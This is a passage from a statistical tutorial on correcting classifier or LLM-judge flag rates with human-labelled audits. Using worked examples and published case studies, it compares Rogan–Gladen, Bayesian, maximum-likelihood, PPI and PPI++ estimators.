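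A correction can also add a lot of uncertainty while leaving the estimate almost unchanged. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) surveyed security flaws in "skills", packages that extend what AI agents can do. Its classifier marked 26.1% of them as vulnerable. In a validation set of 200, it had caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and cleared 129 of 137 harmless ones, and the corrected rate was 26.5%. The change is small because the rate in the survey is close to the crossover rate for these error rates, which is 25%. The paper instead attributes the small change to the classifier's high specificity, but the same classifier would flag about 7.4% of skills if only 2% were vulnerable. Uncertainty about the two error rates alone gives the 26.5% a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, by the variance formula.

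### An interval for small audits

The usual 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 3.1% in the running example. It is unreliable when the audit contains few errors of one kind, and it fails when there are none. If the classifier raised no false alarms in the audit, q0(1 − q0) would be zero and the formula would include no uncertainty about the specificity.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, estimates a specificity of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, using 174 reports that people had checked. Even if all 174 had been true negatives, the result would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

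Lang and Reiczigel proposed an adjusted interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues adopted it for LLM judges. For the running example it goes like this:

1. Add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. The sensitivity becomes 17/22 = 0.773 and the specificity 937/982 = 0.954. Add 1.92 flags and 1.92 passes (half of 1.96² each) to the scored set, which hardly changes p.
2. Recalculate the corrected rate with these values. It is now 1.26%.
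3. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [θ̂·q1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ̂)·q0(1 − q0)/m0], using the adjusted values and sample sizes throughout. The shift is 0.04 points, which moves the centre to 1.31%.
4. Calculate the standard error from the variance formula, again with the adjusted values. It is 0.92 points.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the centre and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

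The resulting interval is 0% to 3.1%. The human labels alone gave 1.1% to 2.9%, which excludes a rate of zero.

In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, but the adjusted interval contained it close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates. The adjustment used 200 labelled responses, 100 of each true class. On real votes about chatbot answers, the adjusted interval contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits and was 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Neither test resembles a random audit of rare violations, which might contain 20 violations or fewer. *Counting the Uncounted* warns that intervals can contain the true rate less often than intended when the condition of interest is very rare.

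### Estimates below zero

If the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. For example, if the classifier in the running example flagged 4.0% of responses in a second batch, the corrected rate would be (4.0 − 4.49)/0.755 = −0.65%. Ausvet's guidance for its calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* describes results below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Such a result may mean that the classifier behaves differently on the new batch. When violations are rare, though, chance often produces negative estimates. If the true rate were 0.1% and the developer knew the error rates about as precisely as in the running example, the estimate would be negative about 45% of the time.

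Most evaluators replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to count similar pairs of review comments, did so whenever the flagged rate fell below 3.2%, the classifier's measured false-positive rate. That threshold itself comes from three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. (The study's bootstrap does allow for this, by drawing new values of the sensitivity and specificity in each round.)

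Truncating makes a single result presentable, but it biases the average upward. In the 0.1% example, the truncated estimates would average about 0.4%, four times the true rate. Anyone averaging corrected rates over many batches or topics should keep the negative values and truncate only the final average.

A flagged rate of zero is harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports one for an LLM judge that monitored transaction agents, and concludes that a 0% judge rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is true if the judge's sensitivity is unknown, because a judge that never flags anything would also have a 0% rate. A known sensitivity makes a bound possible. For example, no flags among 1,000 random responses would put the flagged rate below about 0.3%, and if the judge catches one violation in five, the true rate would be below about 1.5%. But the study's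 sensitivity of about 0.2 can't be used for this bound, because it applies to patterns of failure, while the judge's rate applies to conversation turns.

### When the raw count is closer to the truth

Mean squared error is an estimate's variance plus the square of its bias, so it accounts for both the raw count's bias and the corrected rate's noise. According to Fiedler, Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw count.

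In the running example this happens around the crossover rate of 18%, where the classifier's false alarms and misses cancel. At true rates between about 14% and 23%, the raw count is off by less than 1.1 points, which is roughly the standard error of the corrected rate there. Outside that range the corrected rate is more accurate. At a true rate of 2%, its error is 0.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the raw count.

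This is a weak reason to report the raw count. The developer would need to know the true rate to tell that it lies in the favourable range, and the raw count's narrow interval would still be wrong for almost every rate in that range.

### Dividing the labels between violations and harmless responses

Since the correction uses the audit only to measure error rates, the audit need not contain violations in their natural proportion. Lee and colleagues ask which mix gives the shortest interval for a fixed number of labels. When the judge is nearly perfect, their answer is approximately

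m0 = (1/p − 1)·√κ·m1, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1).

A class should get more of the labels if it is more common or if the judge gets it wrong more often. The developer first labels a pilot sample of about ten responses from each class to estimate κ. In the paper's simulation, this method gave shorter intervals than splitting 200 labels equally.

The rule is less useful for rare violations. For the running example, it recommends about 8 harmless responses for each violation, or 891 harmless responses and 109 violations out of 1,000. At a true violation rate of 2%, that mix gives a standard error of 0.91 points, slightly worse than the 0.90 expected from an ordinary random sample of 980 and 20. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the violation rate, which works for a nearly perfect classifier but not for one that flags 5.5% of responses when about 2% are violations. The best mix, about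 960 and 40, would give 0.89 points. An equal split would give a much worse 1.2 points because it leaves fewer labels for estimating the false-positive rate.

Violations for the pilot are also hard to collect, because someone has to label responses to find out which are violations. The developer would have to label about 500 random responses to find ten. Searching only flagged responses would be quicker, but the classifier has caught every violation among them, so the measured sensitivity would be 100% unless the developer also sampled unflagged responses and weighted the results. Violations from a red-teaming exercise may be easier or harder to detect than those in ordinary traffic. For this classifier and this violation rate, the effort isn't worthwhile, because the sensitivity accounts for only 3% of the variance.

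### Using outside knowledge of the error rates

The developer can gain far more from outside information about the false-positive rate. Suppose earlier audits of the same classifier version covered another 9,020 harmless responses and found 405 false alarms. Combined with the current audit, that makes 449 false alarms in 10,000 harmless responses. The corrected rate stays at 1.34%, but its standard error falls from 0.88 to 0.33 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of the estimate from the human labels alone.

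Pooling old and new harmless responses assumes that the classifier wrongly flags both at the same rate. If the pooled estimate of the false-positive rate were half a percentage point too low, the corrected violation rate would be about 0.65 points too high, which is twice its standard error after pooling.

Bayesian methods can use such information without assuming it is fully accurate. The analyst describes each error rate by a prior distribution, a curve showing which values are plausible before seeing the new data, and combines these priors with the data to get a posterior distribution for the violation rate. The usual prior for a proportion is a beta distribution. For x successes in k trials, its parameters are x + 1 and k − x + 1, so the audit's specificity becomes a beta distribution with parameters 937 and 45. The parameters can also come from an expert's best guess and a plausible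 limit. Ausvet offers a calculator that accepts a beta distribution for each error rate. If the old responses may differ from the new ones, the analyst can make the curve wider than the old counts imply.

The posterior never extends below zero, so it needs no truncation. But a Bayesian model adds no information of its own, so if the developer estimates the error rates from the current audit alone and treats all violation rates as equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 3.0%, nearly the same as the adjusted interval.

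A corrected rate can depend a great deal on the false-positive rate. Suppose 45 of 3,000 people (1.5%) test positive in an antibody survey, and earlier checks of the test found two false positives in 400 samples without antibodies. The false-positive rate in those checks was 0.5%, but they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, in which case every positive result in the survey could be false. A Bayesian model can also let the test's error rates vary between validation studies, but with few studies, the corrected rate depends heavily on how much variation the prior allows. An evaluator who borrows a false-positive rate from other models or topics also has to choose such a prior, and should show how the corrected rate changes with it.

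### Fitting the rate and the error rates together

If the audit is a random sample, its 20 violations in 1,000 responses are direct evidence about θ, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the audit labels only to measure q1 and q0.

Chen and colleagues describe a maximum likelihood estimator that uses everything. It searches for the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed counts most probable: the four cells of the audit table and the flagged and passed totals of the scored set. A computer usually does the search, but here the answer is simple enough to calculate by hand. The classifier flagged 5,560 of all 101,000 responses, or 5.505%. In the audit, 16 of 60 flagged responses and 4 of 940 passed responses were violations. Applying those shares to the whole gives

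0.05505 × 16/60 + 0.94495 × 4/940 = 1.87%.

The standard error is just under 0.4 points, and the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.6%. This finally improves on the human labels alone, but only modestly. At a true rate of 2%, the 100,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 240 more human labels would. But the developer has to assume that the audit and the scored set have the same violation rate, an assumption the Rogan–Gladen estimator does not require.

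Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict this search to a range of error rates, because the best fit may involve implausible values when labels are scarce. An earlier version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, took the range from known bounds on the judge's performance. The later version calculates it from the audit, as the middle 75% of a beta distribution for each error rate.

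In the running example, the limits are about 3.8% to 5.3% for the false-positive rate and about 0.67 to 0.87 for the sensitivity. The unconstrained fit has a false-positive rate of 4.1% and a sensitivity of 0.785. Both are within the limits, so the constrained estimate is the same as the unconstrained one, 1.87%.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on several real data sets. They estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments in one, and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers in another, with a Llama model as the judge. The constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unstratified methods, the same reduction that 10% more labels would give. The gains were largest when there were few labels. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic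 comments and 30% on the unsafe answers. Taking the limits from the same labels used in the fit worked in these tests, but the paper's theory does not cover it.

The theory also covers the simpler case in which the analyst fixes both error rates at assumed values. If the values are right, the estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.10 points at a true rate of 2% in the running example. If they are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data cannot remove, and when violations are rare, almost all of that bias comes from the false-positive rate. Setting the false-positive rate one point too low would raise the estimate by about 1.2 points, while setting the sensitivity ten points too low would raise it by about 0.25. Fixed values beat the unconstrained fit here only if the assumed false-positive rate is within about 0.3 points of the truth. Few developers know their classifier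 that well, and the permitted error shrinks as the audit grows.

### A benchmark that reports corrected rates

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used Forman's adjusted count to measure how often 17 language models express authoritarian attitudes. In one part of the benchmark, the models discussed statements from psychological questionnaires in their own words. Three LLM judges rated each answer, which counted as authoritarian only if all three rated it that way. On 200 human-labelled answers, this panel had a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, a difference (J) of 0.35.

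They calculated intervals with a joint bootstrap, which resamples both the human-labelled answers and the models' answers, so the intervals include the uncertainty about the judges. The intervals are very wide. The corrected rate was 16.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 (interval 7.4% to 35.7%) and 79.0% for GigaChat (interval 51.6% to 100%). GigaChat's corrected rate corresponds to a flagged rate of roughly 31%. If the panel's sensitivity were 0.30 instead of 0.38, the same flagged rate would mean that practically every answer was authoritarian.

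Requiring all three judges to agree kept false alarms down but missed many authoritarian answers. Each judge alone had a higher J than the panel, up to 0.49 for Falcon H1R 7B, whose false-positive rate was 0.12. The panel is still the better choice for rare behaviour. With random audits of equal size, the standard error of its corrected rate would be about a quarter smaller than Falcon's as the true rate approaches zero. At a true rate of 30%, which is closer to many of the models' questionnaire scores, Falcon's standard error would be about 10% smaller than the panel's. Einwiller and colleagues also used the panel to limit the cultural bias of any single judge.

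Another part of the benchmark used 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues, and the rates were low. The judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 4, had a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false-positive rate that rounded to 0.00. That false-positive rate was estimated from a held-out fifth of 296 labelled responses, far too few to establish that it is zero. The flagged rates provide a better check, since a false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of responses the judge flags. One model had a corrected rate of 0.5%, which implies the judge flagged about 3 of its 1,000 responses. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would explain all three. For Grok 4.1 Fast, with a corrected rate of 7.7%, the same false-positive rate would only lower the estimate to about 7.2%.

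## Correcting the count with the classifier's average error on audited responses

The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by Youden's J, which magnifies the noise when the classifier is weak. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the classifier's average error, so the developer doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

### Subtracting the average error

In the running example the calculation has three steps:

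1. Average the classifier's verdicts on the scored set, with a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. This is the flagged rate, 5.5%.
2. For each audited response, subtract the human label from the verdict. A false alarm gives +1, a missed violation gives −1 and an agreement gives 0. The average is (44 − 4)/1,000, or 4.0%.
3. Subtract the average error from the flagged rate: 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5%.

Write V for a verdict and Y for a human label, with a bar for an average and a subscript for the set, n for scored and m for audited. The estimate is then

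θ̂ = V̄ₙ − (V̄ₘ − Ȳₘ).

It is unbiased for any classifier, as long as the audit is a random sample from the same population and its labels played no part in tuning the classifier. The proof takes two lines. On average over repeated samples,

V̄ₙ equals p, and V̄ₘ − Ȳₘ equals p − θ,

so θ̂ equals p − (p − θ) = θ.

This argument holds whatever the classifier's error rates are. Even if the classifier flagged responses by tossing a coin, the corrected estimate would be right on average, although any single estimate would be very noisy.

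The name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, but the formula is much older. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to survey statisticians who published it in 1976. They had easily obtained predictions for every member of a population and harder-to-obtain measurements for a few, as the developer does. Mozer complains that the newer literature does not fully acknowledge this origin. Angelopoulos and colleagues do, however, say in their review of related work that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

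The variance has one part from each sample:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(V − Y)/m.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Var(V − Y) is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average error, which here is 0.048 − 0.04² = 0.0464. Dividing by 1,000, adding the tiny contribution from the scored set and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.8%.

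If the 100,000 responses are the whole population of interest, such as one day's traffic, and the audit is drawn from them, the developer knows the flagged rate exactly and the first term disappears. Mozer's formula for this case also makes the other term slightly smaller, but the standard error only falls to 0.68 points.

### When subtracting adds noise

Human labels alone gave a standard error of 0.44 points, so adding the classifier's 100,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise. This is because a count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, and the PPI correction depends on a larger count than the human estimate does. The human estimate is based on 20 violations, a count that varies by about 4.5, or 0.45 points in a sample of 1,000. The correction is based on 48 disagreements between the classifier and humans, a count that varies by about 6.9, or 0.69 points.

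For rare violations, a quick check is whether the audit contains fewer disagreements than violations. If it does, PPI helps. In the example, the 44 false alarms alone are more than twice the number of violations. With the same four misses, PPI would beat the estimate from human labels alone only if there were 15 false alarms or fewer. With the classifier as it is, PPI helps once the true violation rate is above about 5.6%.

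*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) describes a milder risk, that with poor predictions the variance approaches that of the labels alone. This is true when the predictions hardly vary between items, but a classifier that wrongly flags 4.5% of harmless responses adds variation that can raise the variance well above that of the labels alone.

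### Giving the verdicts less weight

Rearranging the PPI formula suggests a remedy:

θ̂ = Ȳₘ + (V̄ₙ − V̄ₘ).

PPI starts from the violation rate human reviewers found in the audit, 2.0%, and subtracts the full 0.5 points by which the classifier's flag rate was lower in the scored set than in the audit. (The Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts 1/J = 1.32 times as much, which gives 1.34%.) But most flags are false alarms, so a half-point difference in flag rates is weak evidence of a half-point difference in violation rates.

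PPI++, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also proposed in 2023, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

θ̂(λ) = Ȳₘ + λ(V̄ₙ − V̄ₘ).

The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. A weight of 1 gives PPI and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The variance is

Var(Y)/m + λ²·Var(V)·(1/n + 1/m) − 2λ·Cov(Y, V)/m,

where Cov(Y, V), the covariance, measures how far labels and verdicts move together. This is a parabola in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

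λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(Y, V)/Var(V).

In the audit, 1.6% of responses are violations that the classifier flagged, so the covariance is 0.016 − 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0148. The variance of the classifier's verdicts is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. The best weight is therefore 0.990 × 0.0148/0.0564 = 0.26, and the estimate is 2.0 − 0.26 × 0.5 = 1.87%. Its standard error is 0.40 points, and its interval is 1.1% to 2.6%.

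The parabola also explains why PPI at full weight failed earlier. Its lowest point is at a weight of 0.26, which is closer to 0 than to 1, and because a parabola is symmetric, a weight of 1 does worse than a weight of 0. PPI at full weight does better than the human labels alone only when the best weight is above one half.

Putting the best λ back into the variance gives

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/m × (1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)),

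where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. The part before the multiplication sign is the variance of the human labels alone, so ρ²·n/(n + m) is the share of it that the classifier removes. In the example ρ is 0.445 and ρ² is 0.198. The variance falls by just under 20%, as if the developer had labelled about 1,240 responses instead of 1,000.

The next table shows how that figure depends on the classifier and on the violation rate, with 1,000 labels and 100,000 scored responses throughout.

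| True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | ρ² | 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 4.5% | 0.01 | 1,010 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 4.5% | 0.20 | 1,240 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 4.5% | 0.30 | 1,420 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 1% | 0.49 | 1,930 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.75 | 3,880 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4.5% | 0.58 | 2,340 |

At a true rate of 2%, cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would help more than catching every violation. At a true rate of 0.1%, the classifier is nearly useless for this purpose because false alarms far outnumber real violations.

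Scoring more responses with the classifier soon adds little precision. With 10,000 scored responses instead of 100,000, the 1,000 labels would still give an estimate as precise as about 1,220 labels would alone. With unlimited scored responses, that number would rise only to about 1,250.

*Standard annotation budget*, a tutorial for the GLIDE software library, simulates a more favorable case. It has 2,200 conversations, a true hallucination rate of 10%, a judge that reports about half that rate, and a correlation of 0.65 between the judge's labels and human labels. The 200 human labels alone gave an estimate of 7.5%, with an interval from 3.8% to 11.2%. PPI++ gave 8.2%, with an interval from 5.4% to 11.1%, and the software reported that this made the 200 labels as informative as 328 labels used alone. This is a real gain, but the interval is still almost six points wide, so the tutorial's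 claim that 200 annotations are all a user needs is too strong.

### Counting each flag as part of a violation

The weight of 0.26 is the difference in violation rate between flagged responses and those that passed. In the audit, 16 of the 60 flagged responses were violations (26.7%), as were 4 of the 940 that passed (0.4%). The difference is 26.2 percentage points, which equals Cov(Y, V)/Var(V). Each extra flag should therefore raise the estimate by 0.26 of a violation.

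The developer can therefore skip the covariance and count each flagged response as 0.267 of a violation and each passed response as 0.004. The maximum likelihood fit in the previous section did this for the audit and the scored set together, and its estimate of 1.87% is exactly the PPI++ estimate. Chen and colleagues explain why the two match. The ideal value for a verdict is the probability that a response with that verdict is a violation. PPI in effect uses the verdict itself as that probability, so it counts a flag as a certain violation. PPI++ uses a straight line, which can match the probabilities for both verdicts because a line can pass through any two points. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is therefore as precise in large samples as any method that uses no outside information.

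The shares depend on the violation rate, just as precision does, so they apply only to the population that the audit came from. The weighted estimate also can't fall below 0.4%, because it always counts 0.4% of the passed responses as violations. PPI at full weight, by contrast, gives a negative estimate whenever the flagged rate is below 4.0%.

Using a single weight for every flag can also waste information. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case in which predictions rise with the true values over half of their range and fall over the other half. The overall correlation is therefore zero, and PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using only the predictions from the informative half would cut the variance by up to about 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the analyst applies the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled data. A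 judge that works well in English and poorly in Zulu might have the same problem, although such complete cancellation is unlikely. The usual remedy is to group the responses and correct each group separately, which also affects how best to choose responses for the audit.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Many classifiers produce a score, such as a probability of violation, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. PPI and PPI++ can also use the score instead of the verdict. The formulas stay the same, except that the average score replaces the flagged rate.

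A score can save more labels because a threshold treats all flags alike. Suppose the classifier in the running example flags everything that scores 0.5 or more, and the 1,000 audited responses fall into four bands:

| Score | Responses | Violations | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Below 0.1 | 850 | 1 | 0.1% |

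The top two bands hold the familiar 60 flags and 16 violations, but the highest scores are six times as likely as the others to be right. Suppose the bands make up 1.8%, 3.7%, 8.8% and 85.7% of the scored set. Weighting each band by its audited share gives 1.84%, with a standard error of about 0.35 points instead of 0.40. The 1,000 labels are now worth about 1,580 instead of 1,240. (This is slightly flattering, since the same labels supplied the four shares and the measure of how well they work.)

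The gain depends on whether the score contains useful information beyond the verdict. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model for the probability of every category and took the most likely category in that answer as the verdict. The three data sets covered opinion in news sentences, hate speech in online comments and types of protest event. They estimated regression coefficients, such as the difference in the share of hate speech between platforms, rather than a single overall rate.

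At full weight, using probabilities instead of verdicts lowered the error in all nine combinations of model and data set, by 3.4% to 20.8%. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, matching those gains with verdicts would take roughly 7% to 59% more labels. Without any human correction, probabilities gave lower error than verdicts in only five of the nine combinations.

Wang and Li also fitted a model that learned from the human labels how to use the LLM's output. Probabilities still did better than verdicts every time, but their advantage fell to between 0.6% and 4.1%. Much of the larger gain therefore probably came from probabilities being less extreme than 0 and 1, since a fitted weight makes verdicts less extreme too.

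Their results also include a real case of the problem in the running example. On both the hate-speech and protest data, using verdicts at full weight did worse than using human labels alone for all three models. Using probabilities instead did better than human labels alone for every model on the protest data, but only for Claude Sonnet 5 on the hate-speech data.

### Recalibrating scores on the audit sample

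When an LLM judge gives a response a 0.9 probability of being a violation, it may be right only 60% of the time. PPI removes the average of such errors, but it gives the scores full weight, so variation in the errors still adds noise. PPI++ can shrink all the scores by the same factor, but this can't correct a judge that is overconfident at high scores and accurate at lower ones. Recalibration replaces each score with the fraction of similarly scored audited responses that humans labeled as violations.

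The bands in the table are a coarse way to do this. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method called isotonic regression, which finds the bands automatically. It only assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of violation:

1. Sort the audited responses by score and start with each human label, 0 or 1, as its own value.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, merge the two and give both their average.
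3. Repeat, merging whole blocks, until the values never fall.

For example, six responses sorted from the lowest score to the highest might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The developer then replaces each raw score in the scored set with the corresponding new value. With only two possible scores, flag and pass, the method reproduces the audited shares of 26.7% and 0.4%.

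The method has no settings to choose and works on top of any classifier. But *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) points out that the method's guarantee covers only the data used for the fit. In the example with six responses, the two highest-scoring responses were both violations, so the fitted curve gives any response that scores as high a 100% chance of being a violation, which two labels can't support. An audit with 20 violations will produce several blocks with almost as few labels.

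PPI's correction can't fix this mistake if it uses the same labels that the curve was fitted to. Each block's value is the average of its own labels, so the average error on the audit, and therefore the correction, is exactly zero. The residuals are also smaller than they would be on new responses, which makes the interval too narrow. Cross-fitting solves both problems because it measures the errors on responses that were not used to fit the curve. When the audit is small, using a few bands chosen before labelling is simpler.

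### When the weight comes from few labels

The formula for the best weight assumes that the developer knows the covariance between labels and verdicts, but in practice the developer estimates it from the audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues claimed that PPI++ always improves on intervals from the labels alone, but their proof is for large samples, and the method is most attractive when labels are scarce.

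Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens in small samples, assuming an unlimited scored set. PPI++ beats the human labels only if the correlation between label and verdict is above a threshold that depends on the number of labels. For normally distributed data the threshold is

1/√(m − 2).

The threshold correlation is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.14 for 50 and 0.03 for 1,000. Below it, errors in the estimated weight add more noise than the classifier removes. The correlation of 0.445 in the running example is far above the threshold for 1,000 labels, so estimating the weight adds very little noise there.

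Using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the rate also introduces a small bias. It tends to make the interval too narrow as well, because the weight is chosen to minimize the estimated variance in that particular sample. Mani and colleagues also study a version with two-fold cross-fitting, which removes the bias. But each weight is then chosen using half the labels, so for normal data the threshold rises to 1/√(m/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels.

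For yes-or-no labels, Mani and colleagues give an exact variance instead of a simple threshold. It depends on how often the classifier flags responses, how often its flags are right and how often its passes are right. In their illustration with 20 labels, the best method depended on where the classifier fell within a plausible range of quality. With 50 labels, PPI++ was best across the whole range. They acknowledge that an evaluator who knows nothing about the classifier's quality can't use this calculation to choose a method.

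When violations are rare, the number of labels overstates how informative the audit is. If the true rate is 2%, an audit of 100 responses has a 13% chance of containing no violations. The estimated covariance is then zero, so the weight is zero, the estimate is 0%, and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact interval for the same audit would extend to about 3.6%. In an audit with only a few violations, the developer is safer using an exact interval from the human labels, or a weight fixed beforehand from an earlier audit of the same classifier. An outdated weight makes PPI++ less precise but does not bias the estimate.

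### Planning the number of labels

A developer who knows roughly how good the classifier is can calculate how large an audit needs to be before paying for it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for the audit size needed to reach a given power, which is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size. When the scored set is much larger than the audit, the formulas reduce to the rule of thumb that PPI++ needs about 1 − ρ² times as many labels as a study without a classifier.

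The developer can calculate ρ² from an assumed violation rate, sensitivity and specificity. The flagged rate p follows from these by the usual formula, and then

ρ² = θ(q1 − p)² / [(1 − θ)·p(1 − p)].

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of ruling out a violation rate of 3% when the true rate is 2%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard error can then be at most 1/(1.96 + 0.84) = 0.357 percentage points. With human labels alone, the developer would need 0.02 × 0.98/0.00357², or about 1,540 labeled responses. With the classifier from the running example and 100,000 scored responses, the full formula gives about 1,240, or about 300 fewer.

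The plan depends on accurate inputs. If the developer had assumed a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 4.5%, the formula would have given only about 800 labels. With the real classifier, an audit of that size would have a 61% chance, rather than an 80% chance, of ruling out a violation rate of 3%. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the study might well be inconclusive. A small pilot audit is a sensible precaution, and it should focus on the false-positive rate, because ρ² depends most on that rate when violations are rare.

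Chen, Guo and Li treat the size of the scored set as fixed, since the number of labels is usually the constraint. They also note that for a single rate, 1 − ρ² limits what any correction can achieve with the same predictions. A developer who can't audit as many responses as the formula requires needs a better classifier or more informative scores, because a different estimator won't reduce that number.

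### A corrected rate for 17.7 million tweets

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, applied PPI to 17.7 million German tweets from 2021 to 2023 to estimate how many antagonize an opponent, by portraying them as an enemy or insulting them, and how many merely criticize. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters classified every tweet as antagonization, criticism or neither. The two researchers each labelled the same random sample of 1,000 tweets and resolved their 256 disagreements by discussion.

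The model classed 34.2% of the tweets as antagonizing. On the labelled tweets it overcounted by 1.5 points, so the corrected rate is 32.7%, with a PPI interval from 30.2% to 35.3%. Pournaki and Olbrich point out that resampling the 17.7 million verdicts would have given an interval of about ±0.02 points, because resampling treats every verdict as correct. The PPI interval is about a hundred times wider, and almost all of its width comes from the 1,000 labels.

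They fixed the weight at 1. This worked reasonably well for antagonization, because a third of the tweets belong to that category. Their published counts imply that human labels alone would have given an interval of about ±2.9 points, compared with ±2.5 for PPI. The best weight, 0.62, would have narrowed the interval to about ±2.3 points and given nearly the same estimate, 32.8%.

The result for criticism is less secure. The model classed 16.8% of all tweets as criticism, and the correction raised this to 21.1%, with an interval from 18.7% to 23.4%. But the researchers labelled only 16.9% of their sample as criticism, which is below that interval. The discrepancy arises because the model classed 12.6% of the labelled tweets as criticism, compared with 16.8% of the whole collection. Fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 1,000 tweets would show a gap that large.

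The two sets probably differed in some way. Pournaki and Olbrich tested candidate models with one program and ran the chosen model on the full collection with another, which may have changed some verdicts. If so, the human figure of 16.9% is still sound and the corrected rate is too high. If instead the labelled tweets were not a representative sample, the human figure is wrong as well. PPI at full weight adds the whole 4.2-point gap to the estimate. PPI++ would have added about half and given 18.9%, but a smaller weight doesn't correct a mismatch between the samples. Pournaki and Olbrich also used the same 1,000 labels to refine the prompt and choose among 34 models, so the classifier may be somewhat less accurate than the measured errors suggest.

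Pournaki and Olbrich also report a rise in antagonization, from 28.4% between October 2021 and July 2022 to 37.2% in the same months a year later. There were too few labels to correct each month separately, so they subtracted the same overcount of 1.5 points throughout. They acknowledge that this assumes the model's average error stayed constant for more than two years. Subtracting the same amount from both periods doesn't change the difference between them, so the reported rise is the same as the rise in the model's uncorrected verdicts.

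Their figures for different political camps give some reason for doubt. The model undercounted antagonization by 2.6 points among right-leaning accounts and overcounted it by 7.9 points among accounts in neither camp. If ten percent of all tweets shifted from those accounts to right-leaning ones, the overall error would change by about one point. That is too little to explain a rise of almost nine points, but the model's errors could also have changed as the topics did. The labeled tweets are dated, so the researchers could roughly check this by calculating the overcount separately for the two periods.

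## Choosing between the corrections

In the running example, the human labels alone give 2.0%, PPI++ 1.87%, PPI 1.5% and the Rogan–Gladen estimator 1.34%. The developer can choose between them by checking whether the audit is a random sample of the population in the report and how well the classifier separates violations from harmless responses. If the audit is a random sample of that population, PPI++ is the most precise. If the violation rate has changed since the audit, Rogan–Gladen may be the only correct one.

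### When the audit matches the population

All four estimates have the form of the PPI++ formula, θ̂ = Ȳₘ + w(V̄ₙ − V̄ₘ), and differ only in the weight w.

| Estimate | Weight w | Violation rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.0% | 0.44 |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.26 | 1.87% | 0.40 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.32 | 1.34% | 0.88 |

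The estimate becomes less precise as w moves away from the best weight, 0.26. The best weight is a difference between two shares, so it cannot exceed 1. PPI uses a weight of 1, while the Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/J, is at least 1 for any classifier that beats chance. PPI is therefore more precise than Rogan–Gladen whatever the violation rate.

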